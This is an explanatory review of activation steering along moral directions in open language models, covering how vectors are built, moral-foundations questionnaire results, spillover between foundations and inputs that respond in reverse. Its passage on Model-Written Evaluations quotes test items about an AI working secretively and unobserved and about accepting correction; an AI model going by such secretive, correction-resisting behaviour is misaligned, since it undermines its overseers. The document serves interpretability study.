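# Unreliable and off-target effects of steering language models along moral directions

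## What a moral direction is and how steering tests it

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, called activations, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. Researchers record the activations on two sets of texts, such as descriptions of harmful and harmless acts, and take the difference between the two as a direction. They then shift the activations along that direction while the model responds to a different prompt. The direction is a moral one when the two sets differ in a moral respect, such as harm, fairness, ethical theory, or selfish versus generous motives. Some researchers want to use moral directions to control the values in a model's answers, and others want to use them as evidence of how a model reaches a moral verdict. Both uses require access to the activations, so the experiments run on models whose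 weights anyone can download. These models have between one and seventy billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems of 2026.

### The hidden state

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers called the hidden state, or residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model used in many of these experiments, holds 4,096 numbers per token and passes them through 32 layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons change the numbers further (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*). The model computes its next token from the last token's final hidden state.

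A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so we can check whether the points for harmful acts lie to one side of the points for harmless ones. Steering relies on a stronger assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, that a concept corresponds to a single direction in this space. This may be true of only some concepts. When steering has no effect, one possible reason is that the model does not represent the concept as a single direction.

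### Computing a direction

The commonest recipe is the difference of means. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, run a model on short moral scenarios and keep the hidden state at the last token of each, at a given layer. Let m₁ be the average of these vectors over the scenarios of one kind (breaches of care, for instance) and m₀ the average over a comparison set. Then

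d = m₁ − m₀  and  v = d / ‖d‖,

where ‖d‖ is the length of d, so that v has length one. Suppose a hidden state had two numbers instead of thousands. Three harmful acts give the states (4, 6), (5, 5) and (6, 7), and three harmless acts give (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so d = (3, 4), its length is 5, and v = (0.6, 0.8). To see how far a state lies along v, multiply the two number by number and add up the products (the dot product, h · v). The harmful acts score 7.2, 7.0 and 9.2, the harmless ones 2.2, 3.6 and 2.6. Any threshold between 3.6 and 7.0 tells them apart.

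The alternative is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state h. A logistic probe estimates the probability that an act is harmful as 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)), and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit the labels. The weights form a vector in the space of hidden states, so one can discard b, rescale w to length one and use it as a direction. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) uses this method.

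The two methods can give different directions, because a good classifier gives less weight to dimensions in which hidden states vary a lot for unrelated reasons, whereas the difference of means treats all dimensions alike. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares a range of directions between these two for truthfulness and sentiment. In every model, the direction that detects the concept best is not the one that changes the output most, and the better steering directions are closer to the difference of means. For ethical theories, though, Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, find that the two methods give almost the same vector. The comparison set probably matters more than the method. For example, a care direction built against breaches of loyalty is a different vector from one built against breaches of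 etiquette, though both are called "care".

### Pushing along it

To steer, researchers add the vector to the hidden state at a chosen layer and let the model carry on from there:

h′ = h + αv.

The number α is the dose, and a negative dose moves the state in the opposite direction. If a new act in the small example produces the state (3, 2), its score along v is 3.4, which places it among the harmless acts. A dose of 5 changes the state to (3, 2) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 6), which has a score of 8.4, well inside the harmful range. If the later layers base the verdict on this score, the model should now condemn an act it would otherwise have accepted.

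Studies differ in where they add the vector. Shi adds it only at the last token of the prompt. Xu and Sun add it there and at every token the model generates. Researchers usually pick a middle layer by trying several and keeping the one where steering works best or where the two sets are furthest apart.

The raw value of α means little on its own, because hidden states are longer in some models than in others. To disturb the hidden state by about 14% of its length, Shi needed α = 60 in Qwen2.5-7B and α = 2 in Llama-3.1-8B. Storing Qwen in a compressed format also raised the length of its hidden states from about 50 to about 430. Xu and Sun also compare the push with the length of the average difference between their two conditions, which they call the natural norm. In the small example it is 5, so the push above was one natural norm. The largest dose in their main experiment was gentle, between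 a sixth and a half of the natural norm.

The effect also depends on the readout, the output that researchers score, and a large effect on one readout may not be visible on another. The most sensitive readout is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for one answer ("acceptable", "yes") minus its raw score for the opposite answer. It registers shifts too small to change the answer. If only two answers are possible, a rise from −5 to −3 increases the probability of "acceptable" from 0.7% to 4.7%, and the model still answers "unacceptable". Shi prefers this readout for its sensitivity, because the model gave "acceptable" a probability below 10% on 59% of the benchmark questions. Other studies let the model write freely and have a second language model grade the text, or count the money that the model gives away in an economic game.

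The method took its present form in 2023, after earlier work on arithmetic with word vectors and on vectors found by optimisation. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed a vector from a single pair of prompts, "Love" minus "Hate", and added it while a model continued the words "I hate you because". The model then produced a declaration of love. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs to cancel the peculiarities of each, and added the vector at every token after the prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, a dose of one raised the probability of answers that accept correction, averaged over questions, from 0.57 to 0.83, and a dose of minus one lowered it to 0.45. Larger doses spoiled the text. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024),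 in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the logit difference at seven doses and fitted a line whose slope they call steerability, but on some inputs the slope is negative, which means the vector pushes the answer the wrong way.

### What researchers have built

Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account, sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and Yu and colleagues compute a direction for each. Xu and Sun take the model's internal state when it is asked to decide a dilemma as a Kantian or as a utilitarian would, and subtract its state under a neutral request for a decision with reasons. Shi contrasts two versions of a question, one that cites a social rule and one that points to the outcomes. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) includes related vectors for consequentialist, emotional and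 relational context.

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) constructs directions for 20 human values from the psychological theory of Shalom Schwartz, which arranges values such as benevolence, power and conformity in a circle. It finds each direction by contrasting answers that express the value with answers that are neutral about it. To study motives, researchers use games. In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a vector from the contrast between generous and selfish play in this game, and *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses an altruism vector on the same game. Other directions represent whole characters. For the trait "evil", *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports two grades from 0 to 100 for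 steered texts, one for how evil the text is and one for whether it is coherent.

Xu and Sun warn that a vector's name only describes how it was built. The vector contains everything that differs between the two sets, and an instruction to reason like Kant differs from a neutral one in more than its Kantian content. Shi similarly cautions that a model whose activations separate the two framings has "distinguished two ways of being asked, not adopted a moral theory".

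### Four questions about one vector

Once researchers have a direction, they can ask four things about it:

1. Can one read the concept from the activations?
2. Does adding the direction change the output?
3. Does removing it change the output?
4. Does the model use it when nobody intervenes?

Because all four questions involve the same vector, an answer to one can easily be mistaken for an answer to another. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) already separated several of them. It distinguished experiments that show a correlation, experiments that stimulate a direction, experiments that remove it (a test of necessity), and experiments that remove it and then restore it (a strict test of sufficiency). It also noted that a direction that reads a concept well may not control it.

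In the small example, this can happen if the later layers compute the verdict as 4 times the first number minus 3 times the second. The result is 6 for both the new act (3, 2) and the steered state (6, 6). The direction separates harmful from harmless acts perfectly, but steering along it by any amount leaves the verdict unchanged. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such representations epiphenomenal, meaning that they are present in the activations but have no causal connection to the output. Real models sometimes come close to this. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, the probe's confidence on a case had no correlation with the effect of steering on that case (r = −0.002). Zou and colleagues give an example from truthfulness. On questions that invite popular misconceptions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama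 2 picked the right answer 29.9% of the time under standard scoring, while a direction in its hidden states identified it up to 69.8% of the time. Part of that gap comes from how the model was asked, because it reached 59.2% when prompted to rate in words how true each answer was.

A positive answer to the second question is stronger evidence, but steering can change the output through a mechanism that is inactive when the model runs normally. For example, a later layer might do nothing unless the second number exceeds 10, which no ordinary act causes. A dose of 15 turns (3, 2) into (12, 14), which activates that layer and changes the output. Shi checks for this and finds that 94.2% of the individual numbers in the steered state stay within three standard deviations of their usual values. This check helps, but a state can have normal individual numbers and still be a combination that no text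 produces, such as (6, 1) in the small example. A push in any direction can also change the output, so careful studies compare the vector with random vectors of the same length.

Removal, or ablation, takes out of the hidden state whatever lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

Removing the direction from the state (3, 2) leaves (0.96, −0.72), whose score along v is zero. If the model's verdict then breaks down, the model needed the direction for it. If little changes, the model may not use the direction, or other parts of the model may carry the same information. Liga and colleagues find that models represent which standard a judgment falls under, whether morality, prudence, manners, taste or evidence. Removing the direction for the moral standard, or replacing it with that of another standard, weakens the model's preference for the better of two acts by only 2 to 11% in seven of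 the eight models they tested. Removing the output of ten attention heads that serve judgments of every kind weakens the preference by a fifth to a quarter.

The fourth question has no dedicated experiment. Researchers approach it by intervening as little as possible. Instead of adding an artificial vector, they copy activity from one ordinary run of the model into another, so every value they insert is one the model produced itself. For instance, they might copy activity from a prompt about mocking a crying child into the same prompt about comforting one, and check whether the verdict changes to match. Liga and colleagues locate their attention heads this way, and find that the models need those heads even when the prompt doesn't ask for a verdict. Combined with removal on ordinary inputs, this method is about as close as researchers can currently come to observing a model use a representation.

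### Representing values and being moved by them

To predict human writing, a language model has to keep track of what people condemn, because it must be able to continue a sermon, an indictment or a villain's speech in a novel. We should therefore expect to find moral concepts in the model whether or not they guide its behavior. Finding them is little evidence that the model is guided by human values rather than merely able to describe them well.

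Which of these questions need answers depends on the use. Monitoring a model for signs of harmful content requires only an answer to the first. Restraining a model requires an answer to the second for every input, because steering can backfire on some inputs even when it helps on average. Claiming that a model holds a value requires answers to the third and fourth as well. Yu and colleagues conclude from their steering results that the internal representations and the moral outputs are causally connected. That is a fair answer to the second question, though whether the direction is a cause in the philosophical sense is a separate matter. It leaves open whether the model's own verdicts depend on that direction when nobody is steering it. Even if they do, a model could rate theft unacceptable for reasons that don't affect what it does when it is given a budget and a task.

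## Moral foundation directions in fourteen models

Yu and colleagues steered fourteen models toward and away from five moral concerns, and in nearly every case the models' answers to a psychological questionnaire moved as intended. This is good evidence, and the strongest available, that moral directions can influence moral answers. It is much less clear whether each direction acts on the concern it is named after.

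### The five foundations

Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed, holds that people judge right and wrong through several distinct intuitions. Care responds to suffering, fairness to cheating, loyalty to betrayal of one's group, authority to disrespect for hierarchy and tradition, and sanctity (also called purity) to degradation. The theory calls care and fairness "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding" foundations because they hold groups together. A rival account, the Theory of Dyadic Morality, reduces all of these to perceived harm.

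Psychologists measure the foundations with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which asks people how relevant various considerations are to their moral judgments and how much they agree with various statements. People's scores on the foundations are correlated. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) uses answers from 1,282 Norwegians, in which care and fairness correlate at 0.61 and the binding foundations correlate with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. Care and fairness correlate less strongly with the binding foundations, at 0.08 to 0.37. We should therefore expect pushing a model toward loyalty to shift other foundations somewhat too, since people who value loyalty also tend to value authority.

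### From vignettes to ratings

Yu and colleagues started from a published set of 130 one-sentence scenes, such as a girl laughing at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. They had GPT-5-mini write more in the same style until each foundation had about 200, and human experts reviewed them. Separately, 39 people rated how wrong the acts were on a five-point scale. The original scenes averaged 3.45 and the generated ones 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance.

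A sixth set describes breaches of social norms that are odd or rude but not immoral. Yu and colleagues use it as the comparison set for each foundation vector in their main experiment. The subtraction removes what all the scenes share, such as length and format, but not every irrelevant difference. On a standard sentiment score from −1 to 1, the loyalty scenes average +0.21, the authority scenes −0.19 and the social-norm scenes +0.01, so the loyalty and authority vectors may also carry some difference in tone.

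The care scenes show people being cruel, yet adding the care vector makes a model endorse care more strongly. This makes sense if the vector represents that care is at issue, rather than approval of care. Yu and colleagues similarly describe it as encoding the presence of a foundation relative to a non-moral baseline.

To steer, they add the vector at one layer, at the last token of each questionnaire item. They state the dose as a fraction ρ of the hidden state's usual length at that layer, measured on 10,000 web documents. The seven doses range from −0.20 to 0.20.

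The model never writes an answer. Yu and colleagues take its raw scores for the ratings 1 to 5, convert them to probabilities p(t), and compute the expected rating:

S = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5).

If the probabilities of ratings 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.20, the expected rating is 3.60. If steering changes them to 0.04, 0.08, 0.22, 0.42 and 0.24, the expected rating rises to 3.74, although the most likely answer is still 4. The score for a foundation is the average over its items in the MFQ-2, a newer version of the questionnaire. Yu and colleagues fit a straight line to the seven scores and use its slope to measure how well the steering works.

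### What the steering changed

The fourteen models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of two sizes of Llama-3.1, three sizes of Qwen2.5, Qwen3-30B, and Mistral-7B. The base versions have only learned to continue text, while the instruction-tuned versions have had further training to follow requests. Five foundations per model give 70 combinations, and in 68 of them the score rose in a nearly straight line with the dose. A combination met this standard if it had a positive slope, a p-value of at most 0.05, and an R² of at least 0.90, which means that the line accounts for at least 90% of the variation among the seven scores. The two exceptions were care and authority in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B.

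The size of the effect varies widely between models. Tuned Mistral-7B has a slope of 2.62, so the largest push raises a foundation's score by about half a point on the five-point scale. Tuned Llama-3.1-8B has a slope of 1.42, which gives a rise of 0.28 points. The base versions have slopes of only 0.41 (Llama) and 0.13 (Mistral), and in base Mistral the largest push moves the score by less than 0.03 points. In the Qwen models, the base slopes are instead two to four times the tuned ones.

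Yu and colleagues conclude that tuning suppresses steerability in Qwen and amplifies it in Llama and Mistral. The scoring method could produce such differences by itself, however. Suppose a push adds an amount β·t to the raw score of each rating t, so that higher ratings gain more. The expected rating then changes at the rate

dS/dβ = Var(t),

the variance of the model's own distribution over ratings. A model that gives 60% to a rating of 4 and 40% to a rating of 3 has a variance of 0.24. If it gives them 99% and 1%, the variance is 0.0099, and the same push moves its score 24 times less. Tuning can make a model more or less sure of its ratings, and this would change the slope even if the moral direction stayed exactly the same.

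Within a model, some foundations are also easier to steer than others. In tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the slope per unit of added vector is 0.239 for care, 0.191 for fairness and 0.187 for sanctity, but 0.081 for loyalty and 0.041 for authority.

A second kind of vector does better on authority and loyalty. It comes from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. These directions are called features, and ideally each has one recognisable meaning. Yu and colleagues added together the ten features closest to each foundation vector and steered with the sum. Across four models, this vector had a steeper slope than the ordinary one in 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation. They explain the ordinary vector's weaker results on authority and loyalty by saying that the tuned model represents these concerns in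 much the same way as social norms, so subtracting the social-norm scenes removes part of the signal.

The feature vectors are less precise than this result suggests. In tuned Llama-3.1-8B, they lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by about 3.4 percentage points, while the ordinary vector lowered it by at most 0.6 over the same range of doses. Some of the features have a clear moral meaning, such as descriptions of atrocities for care, but others don't. One of the authority features responds to job titles containing the word "assistant", one of the fairness features to the quality of scientific studies, and one of the care features in Qwen2.5-7B to low-calorie food.

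Steering with the ordinary vectors did little harm to capability over the main range of strengths. Of the eleven models that Yu and colleagues tested on MMLU, none lost more than 2.25 points at strengths up to 0.20. At 0.40, the largest loss was 5.2 points.

### Reading the foundations in ordinary text

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the vectors detect moral content in texts they were not built from. They used Reddit posts that people had labelled with a single foundation, and measured how far each post's hidden state lies along that foundation's vector. The vectors detected the foundations, but weakly. In the base models, at the best layer, a post about authority scored higher than a social-norm text about 61% of the time, and a post about loyalty did so about 56% of the time, where chance is 50% and both figures are medians over the seven models.

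At some layers the directions are reversed, so a foundation's own posts score lower than the comparison texts. This happens in 33% of layers in base Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the foundations, and in 4% after tuning. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the share falls from 25% to 3%. These figures describe reading only and don't directly measure whether steering backfires on particular inputs. The foundations also rank differently on reading and steering. In tuned Llama-3.1-8B, fairness is the only foundation with reversed layers, yet it is the second easiest to steer.

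### How easy the test is to pass

Yu and colleagues steered at every layer of every model. For each combination, they then chose the layer with the steepest slope among those that met the conditions on slope, p-value and fit. They report that 68 of 70 combinations meet these same conditions, but a combination passes if any of the model's dozens of layers passes. Choosing the steepest slope also exaggerates the effect of steering. They could have avoided this by choosing the layer on half of the questionnaire items and reporting the slope on the other half.

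The conditions are also easier to meet than they look. For small pushes, the response to any vector is close to a straight line:

S(α) ≈ S(0) + α (g · v),

where g is the direction in which the score rises fastest at that layer. The slope is g · v, and for a random vector v it is positive half the time. If the layers of a model behaved like only five independent coin tosses, a random vector would have a positive slope at one of them or more in 31 cases out of 32. That is 97%, the same share as 68 out of 70. The true figure for random vectors is probably different, because neighbouring layers behave alike and a push of 0.20 may be too large for the response to be straight. But it could well be high, and Yu and colleagues didn't measure it. They compare their sparse features with a random baseline for similarity, but they never steer with random vectors.

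The size of the slope is better evidence. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector is usually nearly perpendicular to g, so its slope should be small. A slope of 2.62 may well be far larger than random vectors produce. This is doubtful for a slope of 0.13, and base Mistral-7B counts as five successes out of five.

The tuned Qwen3-30B is another reason to give less weight to the number of foundations that passed. Three of its five passed, but its questionnaire scores may be unreliable. Yu and colleagues score both the questionnaire and MMLU from the model's raw scores for the permitted answers. By this method, the tuned model gets 26.45% of the MMLU questions right, where guessing would give 25%, while its base version gets 76.25%. Tuning can hardly have erased all of the base model's knowledge, so the scoring method probably fails to capture the tuned model's answers.

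A vector could also pass without having anything to do with morality. For example, a vector that makes the model favour higher numbers would raise the rating of every statement, and therefore the score of every foundation, which is the plain average of its ratings. This is most likely when the best layer is a late one, where the model has little left to compute and adding the vector acts almost directly on the choice of the next token. The chosen layer in the MMLU tests varies widely in depth. It is layer 3 in tuned Qwen2.5-7B and layer 31, at the end of the network, in base Mistral-7B.

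Checking the other four foundations could rule this out. If the care vector raises care and leaves sanctity unchanged, it isn't simply favouring high numbers. Yu and colleagues report only the score of the foundation they steer, and they give no results for single items. The p-value doesn't provide this information, because it only describes how well seven averages fit a line. The average can rise while ratings of some statements fall, as happened on some inputs in the experiments of Tan and colleagues.

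In an appendix experiment, Yu and colleagues measured effects beyond the target. They built a vector from care scenes minus authority scenes and tested its effect on a questionnaire about Schwartz's basic values and one question about political views. Moral psychology predicts that a push toward care should raise values such as benevolence, lower values such as conformity, and make the model more liberal. For the basic values, the change had the predicted sign in 64 of 84 cases (76%). A preference for high numbers is less able to explain this result, because some of the values should fall and the scoring subtracts each model's average rating.

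The 84 cases are not independent tests, because some scores are averages of others. Every prediction held in four models, three of them base Qwen models, and none held in base Mistral-7B. Several changes are also tiny. In tuned Qwen2.5-32B, no slope exceeds 0.023. The prediction about politics held in only 4 of 14 models. All four Llama models moved the wrong way on politics or not at all, even though their basic values moved as predicted.

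### How separate the directions are

Yu and colleagues' measurements suggest that steering one foundation will often move another. They built vectors to tell the foundations apart in pairs, and found that posts about loyalty and posts about authority are hard to separate in all fourteen models, with the two groups only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations apart. In tuned Llama-3.1-8B the distance is 0.07, whereas sanctity and authority are 0.82 apart. Fairness is also closer to authority than to care in twelve of the models, although the theory's two clusters group fairness with care.

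Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, measured the angles between foundation directions in the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2 models. Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe for each of six foundations (the five above and liberty) on 32 pairs of sentences, each consisting of a moral sentence and a neutral one on the same topic. In the one-billion-parameter model, the directions have an average cosine of 0.26, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Directions built in the same way for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and grammaticality, have an average cosine of only 0.013. The moral directions therefore share something that those non-moral ones lack. It might be morality in general or emotional charge, which Reblitz-Richardson didn't test separately.

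Because of this overlap, steering along one direction also moves the hidden state along others. For example, if two directions of length one have a cosine of 0.26, a push of 10 along the first produces a shift of 2.6 along the second. How much this shift affects the answers depends on how later layers process it.

Directions for the same foundation can also differ widely depending on the texts used to compute them. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the directions in the seven-billion-parameter model, using five of the original published vignettes for each foundation. The two care directions have a cosine of 0.19, and the two authority directions have a cosine of 0.07. Directions for different foundations built from the vignettes have an average cosine of at least 0.42 at every layer. So a care direction resembles a fairness direction from the same texts more than it resembles a care direction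 from different texts. Five vignettes give a noisy estimate, and a shared set of neutral sentences makes directions from one dataset look more alike. Still, a result for one care direction may not hold for another.

In a small test from the same study, Reblitz-Richardson uses 48 prompts to compare each direction's effect on text about its own foundation with its average effect on text about the others in the seven-billion-parameter model. Removing a direction harms text about its own foundation more, and the gap widens from 0.12 at layer 4 to 0.32 at layer 14. Adding a direction gives a gap of 0.08 at a dose of 1, 0.61 at a dose of 5 and 3.59 at a dose of 20.

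This result compares the target with other foundations, which the fourteen-model experiment does not do, and it suggests that the steering is somewhat specific. But a gap of this kind doesn't show how far the other foundations moved. If the target moved by 20 and the rest by 16, the gap would be 4, but the steering would not be precise. Reblitz-Richardson calls the results preliminary because they include no random directions and because the largest effects come at doses that take the model outside its normal range. The gap at a dose of 20 is 45 times the gap at a dose of 1, which also suggests that the model is no longer responding in proportion to the dose.

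### A persona prompt against a one-pair vector

Andersen and Dichas recorded all five foundations while steering. They gave the Norwegian 30-item MFQ to six open models and kept the three that passed an attention check of two items with obvious answers. The other three gave nearly the same rating to every question, which put their averages close to the human ones. Without the check, they would have looked the most human of the six.

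Each steering vector came from a single pair of sentences, such as one for loyalty and one for betrayal, and was five times the difference between their hidden states at layer 15. The table gives the results for Google's Gemma 4, with each foundation scored from 6 to 36.

| Vector added | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
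| Toward loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| Toward betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Toward individualizing | 28.6 | 32.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Toward binding | 17.1 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 |

In Andersen and Dichas's results, the loyalty vector raises loyalty by 5.7 points, but it also raises authority by 8.4 and purity by 5.9, and lowers care and fairness by almost 8 each. The steering would have looked successful if they had reported only the loyalty score. Reversing the vector should lower loyalty, but it raises it by 1.0. The individualizing vector lowers care and fairness and raises the other three foundations, which is the opposite of what its name suggests. The binding vector lowers all five foundations.

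In the other two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, the loyalty vector brought the scores for all five foundations within 0.13 points of one another.

Persona prompts worked much better. Andersen and Dichas told the model that it was a person who cares above all about the vulnerable and about fair treatment, or one who values loyalty, institutions and tradition. Between these personas, the two clusters moved apart by a total of 32.6 out of a possible 60 points for Gemma 4, 21.9 for Qwen3-14B and 20.0 for Qwen3-8B.

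This is not a fair test of prompting against steering in general. The personas come close to telling the model which items to endorse, while the vector was crude because it came from a single pair of sentences and so included every accidental difference between them. The dose was also very large, at five times the full difference between the two conditions, whereas Xu and Sun never went beyond half of that difference. Andersen and Dichas tried doses from 5 to 20 on one of the models that had failed the attention check, and chose the smallest. Yu and colleagues used hundreds of scenes per vector and scaled the dose to each model, so they may have had far less spillover.

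In the Norwegian experiment, Andersen and Dichas also checked how models use the rating scale by rerunning the unsteered questionnaire with the scale reversed, so that 1 meant strong agreement. Qwen3-8B's probability of passing the attention check fell from 99% to about 30%, which suggests that it was responding to the numbers more than to their meaning. A short prompt describing a typical Norwegian respondent brought the probability back to about 98%. Reversing the scale would also be a useful test of the fourteen-model result. A vector that makes a model value care should raise the care score on either scale, while one that makes it favour high numbers would raise the score on the original scale and lower it on the reversed one.

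## Inputs that respond in the opposite direction

A steering vector can raise a model's average score for a behaviour while lowering its score on a large minority of questions. Averages like those in the fourteen-model experiment would not show this. When researchers score each question separately, the score typically moves in the wrong direction on about a third of questions, and on about half for some behaviours. Most of this evidence concerns personality, politics and attitudes to AI, so it is uncertain how far it applies to moral questions.

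### Scoring one question at a time

Tan and colleagues used 40 datasets, nearly all from a collection called Model-Written Evaluations. A language model wrote the collection's questions, 1,000 for each of more than 100 traits and behaviours. A typical question is whether the model would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved". The model answers (A) or (B), one meaning Yes and the other No. In some datasets the two options are full statements instead. Tan and colleagues tested the chat versions of Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, and Qwen 1.5, with 14 billion.

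To build a vector, they recorded the hidden state at the answer twice for every training question, once with the wanted answer attached and once with the unwanted one, and averaged the differences. A dose (λ) of 1 adds this average difference (one natural norm) at the last token of a new question. They used seven doses, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5.

Because these doses are symmetric around zero, the steerability of question i, which is the slope of its logit difference against the dose, reduces to

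sᵢ = (1/7) Σ λ · mᵢ(λ),

where mᵢ(λ) is the logit difference in favour of the wanted answer, the sum runs over the seven doses, and the 7 in the fraction is the sum of their squares. A question with a negative slope is anti-steerable. The formula only multiplies by constants and adds, so the slope of the averaged logit differences is exactly the average of the slopes. A dataset's steerability is therefore a plain mean, and it contains no information about how many questions lie below zero.

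Six invented questions about one trait show what can hide behind such a mean.

| Question | Wanted answer | Logit difference, unsteered | Slope | Logit difference at dose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | −1.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 3 | Yes | −2.0 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| 4 | No | −1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 5 | No | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 6 | No | 2.0 | −1.3 | 0.7 |

The vector moves questions 5 and 6 in the wrong direction, although its mean slope of 0.6 makes it look moderately effective. The model gives the wanted answer whenever the logit difference is above zero, which happens on questions 2, 5 and 6 before steering and on questions 1, 2 and 6 after. Steering raises the average logit difference from −0.27 to 0.33, but the model still gives the wanted answer on only three questions.

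Question 6 also shows that steering can shift the model in the opposite direction without changing its answer. A question counts as anti-steerable however small this shift is, so the share of anti-steerable questions can be much higher than the share of answers that steering changes for the worse.

### Answer words and letters

Tan and colleagues found a wide spread of slopes, including negative ones, in every dataset, and in several datasets almost half the questions were anti-steerable. The wrong choice of layer does not explain the poor results, because when they repeated the search for the best layer on the datasets where steering worked worst, the same layer was best almost every time.

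A share near half can mean that the vector has no systematic effect and produces only small random shifts, about half of them negative. It can also mean that the vector has a strong effect on every question, upwards on some and downwards on others. Tan and colleagues found signs of this second pattern. In datasets with low steerability, the slopes often form two clusters, one on each side of the median, and in some datasets one whole cluster is negative.

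Part of the explanation is the form of the answer. In the table, the questions whose wanted answer is "Yes" have an average slope of 1.7, and those whose wanted answer is "No" have an average of −0.5. We can write each slope as

sᵢ = c + b·zᵢ + rᵢ,

where zᵢ is +1 if the wanted answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No", and rᵢ is whatever remains. Here c, the effect on the trait, is 0.6, and b, the push towards "Yes", is 1.1. Because the questions are balanced, b drops out of the average. It does not drop out of the single questions, and since b is larger than c, a typical "No" question reverses. In this example, the answer word accounts for 74% of the variance in the slopes.

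Tan and colleagues call this steerability bias. In their experiments, the answer word and the answer letter explain much of the variance in some datasets but little in others, where most of the variance has no known source. Models are generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than towards "No", but the letter that is easier to steer towards depends on the dataset. Steering works better towards (B) in a dataset about accepting a neutral change of goals, and towards (A) in one about a model's knowledge of itself.

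Steerability bias differs from a model's tendency to prefer one answer letter whatever the question. That preference raises the logit difference on some questions at every steering strength, which shifts the line up without changing its slope. Researchers can correct the shift by recalibrating the model's scores, but this doesn't correct steerability bias, which affects the slope.

Balanced training data did not prevent the bias either. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter and which word stood for the wanted answer, so any "Yes minus No" component should have cancelled in the average. They don't explain why a bias remains. The vector may partly represent the topic of the questions rather than a position on it, much as Yu and colleagues' care vector seems to represent that care is at issue. A model pushed towards a topic might agree more readily with any statement about it, including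 statements that reject the trait.

On the moral questionnaires, too, a push towards "Yes" or towards high numbers makes some questions respond in reverse only if the test is balanced, so the lack of reported reversals in the fourteen-model experiment does not rule out such a push.

### About a third of the questions

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on 36 of the datasets with the same Llama 2 model to test whether better training prompts would produce a more reliable vector. They compared seven types of prompt, including the original, which attaches an answer to each question. The others used instructions that encourage or discourage the behaviour, five worked examples before the question, or combinations of these. They trained each vector on 250 questions and tested it on 500 others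 at a dose of 1. A question counts as anti-steerable if steering lowers its logit difference.

All seven types raised the average logit difference, and none was clearly best. Depending on the type, the logit difference fell for 29 to 43% of the test questions. This share varied much more across individual datasets, from 3 to 50%.

Joschka Braun's 2025 master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, analyses the same experiments at greater length, so the two works count as one body of evidence. On the six datasets where steering works best, it raises the logit difference by an average of 2.12 to 3.15, depending on the type of prompt, but lowers it for 9.5 to 22.5% of the questions. On the six where steering works worst, it lowers the logit difference for about half the questions, and with some types of prompt it lowers the average too.

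Too little training data does not explain why some inputs respond in the opposite direction. Braun computed steering vectors from increasingly large samples of questions and compared each with one computed from 500 questions. In most datasets, the vector from 150 questions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500. More questions of the same kind would hardly change the vector, and so would hardly change which inputs reverse.

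### Two warning signs in the training data

If sample size isn't the problem, the differences being averaged may be. For a training question i, let Δᵢ be the hidden state with the wanted answer minus the hidden state with the unwanted one, and let s be the steering vector, which is the mean of all N differences. Braun and colleagues measure how well the differences agree by the average cosine between each of them and the vector:

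agreement = (1/N) Σ (Δᵢ · s) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖s‖).

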